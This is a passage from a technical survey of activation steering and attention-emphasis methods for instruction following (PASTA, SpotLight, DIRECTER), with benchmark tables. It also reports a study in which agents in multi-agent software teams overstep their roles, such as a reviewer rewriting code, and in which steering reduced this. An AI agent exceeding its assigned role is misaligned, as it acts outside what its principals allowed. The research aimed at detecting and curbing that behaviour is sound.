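A condition can also vary the strength instead of switching steering on and off. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, used this idea in groups of agents that develop software together, where a code reviewer, for instance, might start rewriting the code. For each role, they computed a difference-in-means vector from prompts with and without the role's instructions. They also trained a linear probe to estimate the probability p that the agent was overstepping its role, and applied

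h' = h + αpv

at every token. This uses the probe only for detection and leaves the steering to the difference in means, which is a sensible division given how badly accurate probe directions often steer.

With Qwen2.5-7B, steering reduced the share of tasks in which any agent overstepped its role from 42.7% to 7.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B in a different agent system, the share fell from 25.3% to 7.8%. Fine-tuning reduced the rates only to 11.5% and 19.3%. Steering also raised the quality of the finished software by 10% to 11%, so here preventing the unwanted behaviour outweighed any damage from the vector. The baseline had no steering, so these figures don't show how much varying the steering strength contributed. The probe may also be less accurate during generation than in training, because Yang and colleagues trained it on the last token of finished outputs but used it while the agent was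 still writing.

### Emphasising a written instruction

When the instruction is already in the prompt, a researcher can increase the model's attention to it instead of adding a steering vector. PASTA, from 2023, reduces attention to all other tokens in selected attention heads. SpotLight, Venkateswaran and Contractor's 2025 method, raises attention to the instruction until it reaches a set share of the total. Neither method needs contrastive pairs, but too much emphasis on the instruction can take attention away from the task.

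*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* compares both methods with a new one, DIRECTER, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one test, the model must answer math word problems in a particular format, and it gets separate scores for the format and the answer. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Method | IFEval, whole prompt | Correct format | Correct answer |
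|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Examples in the prompt | 74.8 | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| PASTA, standard setting | 66.7 | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| PASTA, tuned | 76.5 | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| SpotLight, standard setting | 59.7 | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| SpotLight, tuned | 76.3 | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| DIRECTER | 78.8 | 99.1 | 86.9 |

With its standard setting, SpotLight got the format right almost every time but more than halved the share of correct answers. Tuning recovered most of that loss. A test of format alone would have ranked the standard setting above the tuned one.

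DIRECTER modifies this stored attention data, called the key-value cache. An attention head scores each token by taking the dot product of a query vector with that token's key vector, and tokens with higher scores get more attention. DIRECTER multiplies the keys of the instruction's tokens by 100, which multiplies their scores by 100. An instruction token with a clearly positive score can then take nearly all of a head's attention, while one with a negative score gets almost none.

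A plausibility check keeps this under control. At each step, the model first computes its normal probabilities for the next token and then the steered ones. DIRECTER accepts the steered result only if

p(steered choice) ≥ 0.5 × p(normal choice),

with both probabilities taken from the unsteered model. If the normal choice has a probability of 0.6, for example, the steered choice needs at least 0.3. When it falls short, DIRECTER halves the number of steered layers, keeping those with the most influence, and tries again. If every attempt fails, it uses the normal prediction. It can skip steering altogether when the second most likely token is below the limit, since no other token could pass.

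This check seems to matter more than the choice of what to emphasise. When the researchers kept the number of steered layers fixed, high settings sharply reduced accuracy on IFEval. Adding the check to PASTA and SpotLight in their standard settings substantially improved both methods. Scaling randomly chosen prompt tokens instead of the instruction still raised DIRECTER's average IFEval score from 77.5 to 79.2, compared with 81.8 for the full method. About 40% of the gain may therefore have little to do with emphasising the instruction, although the random-token result varied by about a point between runs.

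GPT-4o mini rated text quality from 1 to 5, and gave 4.40 to DIRECTER, 4.39 to the unsteered model, 4.33 to tuned SpotLight and 4.24 to tuned PASTA. DIRECTER generates about 16% fewer tokens per second than an unsteered model, but it is more than twice as fast as SpotLight.

The gains were smaller on other models, ranging from 0.3 points on Llama-3.2-1B to 3.2 on Qwen2.5-3B, where putting examples in the prompt did slightly better. Examples also matched DIRECTER on the formatted word problems. DIRECTER also requires the instruction's tokens to be identified, and the researchers rewrote IFEval's prompts to separate instructions from tasks.

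The plausibility check also limits what steering can achieve, because it rejects any token that is much less likely than the top token under the unsteered model. This suits instructions the model already follows most of the time, such as leaving out a word, where a small push at the right token is enough. But many steering vectors are meant to make a model do something it would hardly ever do otherwise, and the check would block most of those attempts.
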